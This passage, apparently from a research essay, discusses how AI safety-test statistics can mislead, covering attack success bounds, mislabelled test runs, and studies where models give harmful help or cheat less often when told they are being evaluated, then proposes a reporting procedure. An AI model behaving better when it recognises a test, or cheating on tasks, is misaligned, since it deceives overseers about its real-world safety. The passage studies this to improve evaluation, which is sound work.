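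When a request looks like a cyberattack, Anthropic's safeguards can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the same experiment, Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself in the test with the older attacker and 2,826 in the test with the stronger one, and no attack succeeded on any of them. For the 369, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.8% if the requests are independent. But they come from at most 40 scenarios, and if requests within a scenario always have the same outcome, the bound is about 7%. They are also the requests that the safeguards let through, so they aren't a random sample of attacks. Customers get the whole system, including the older model, and for that system the attack success rates in the two tests were 9.26% and 56.87%.

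Mistakes in running a test can have similar effects. Gray Swan found that earlier test runs labelled as not using a model's extended reasoning had used it.

The most troubling error in a safety test occurs when a model behaves differently while being tested. Burnat and Davidson gave models the same 20 tasks with a line saying that the request was either part of a safety evaluation or from a live user. OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model, gave harmful help in 3.6% of responses under the evaluation wording and 7.1% under the live wording. None of the 20 tasks had more harmful responses under the evaluation wording. The pilot was small, and one task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful responses. But three models from other families tended to refuse less often when told that they were under evaluation. With the second grader's scores, the effect on OLMo stayed in the same direction, but most of the differences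 between models were no longer statistically significant.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), gives a newer example from a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line thus doubled the gap between the two models from 23 percentage points to 46. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

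If models in general fail less often when they recognise a test, the model that best recognises tests has an advantage in safety rankings, and shrinkage would not correct for it. Suppose two models both fail 7% of the time in real use, but one fails only 3.5% of the time under test. As the number of prompts grows, the noise disappears, the estimated reliability approaches one, and the difference between the shrunk estimates approaches the full 3.5 percentage points, even though the models are equally safe in real use.

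Correcting this requires an estimate of how much a model's behaviour changes under test. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports signs that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. But cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed as a result. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

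### A reporting procedure

The methods above suggest a procedure for developers who want to report how safe their best-scoring model is.

1. List every candidate that took the test, including unreleased models, snapshots and alternative system prompts.
2. Give each candidate's failures and attempts, the number of distinct prompts, and the number of runs per prompt. Results for individual prompts let others separate shared errors from errors specific to one model. A developer can publish these under code numbers, so that the prompts don't end up in training data.
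3. State the rule that picked the model, how often it was retested, and what changed between tests.
4. Choose the comparison group and any facts used for prediction before looking at the scores. Publish the fitted prior, and repeat the calculation with at least one reasonable alternative.
5. Report the raw failure rate, the shrunk estimate and a 95% upper limit together.
6. Fix the model and its system prompt, test them on new prompts, and publish the result whatever it is.

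The new test has to be fairly large. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes at least 299 prompts with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the developer could allow up to 12 failures, and the same model would pass 79% of the time.

The new result can then update the shrunk estimate. Suppose the model with 0 failures in 200 tests fails 6 of 500 new ones, or 1.2%. Adding the raw counts gives 6 of 700, or 0.86%, which includes some of the luck that made the model score best. With the prior of a + b = 100, the combined estimate is 9/800, or 1.1%. The 1.2% rate from the new tests alone should appear beside it, because it doesn't depend on any prior.

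The developer could also use the new tests, over several releases, to check the priors. Before the new test, that prior predicts five failures in 500 prompts. If models keep failing more often than their shrunk estimates predict, either the prior is too favourable or the old prompts have influenced development. The new test can't reveal errors that it shares with the old one, so the developer also needs checks by human graders and comparisons with behaviour in real use.

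This procedure is a proposal, and its parts have been tested mainly on other kinds of data. The closest work on AI models covers only part of it. Kher and colleagues apply Bayesian estimates to refusals but use no data from other models. They cite a 2026 method by Hsu and Shekhar that uses earlier models' benchmark results to help evaluate a new language model, which is closer to what a shrunk safety estimate would need. A developer with results for a dozen models on one version of a test could easily try the idea by setting aside the results from half of each model's prompts and checking whether raw or shrunk failure rates from the other half better predict the failures in the results set aside.
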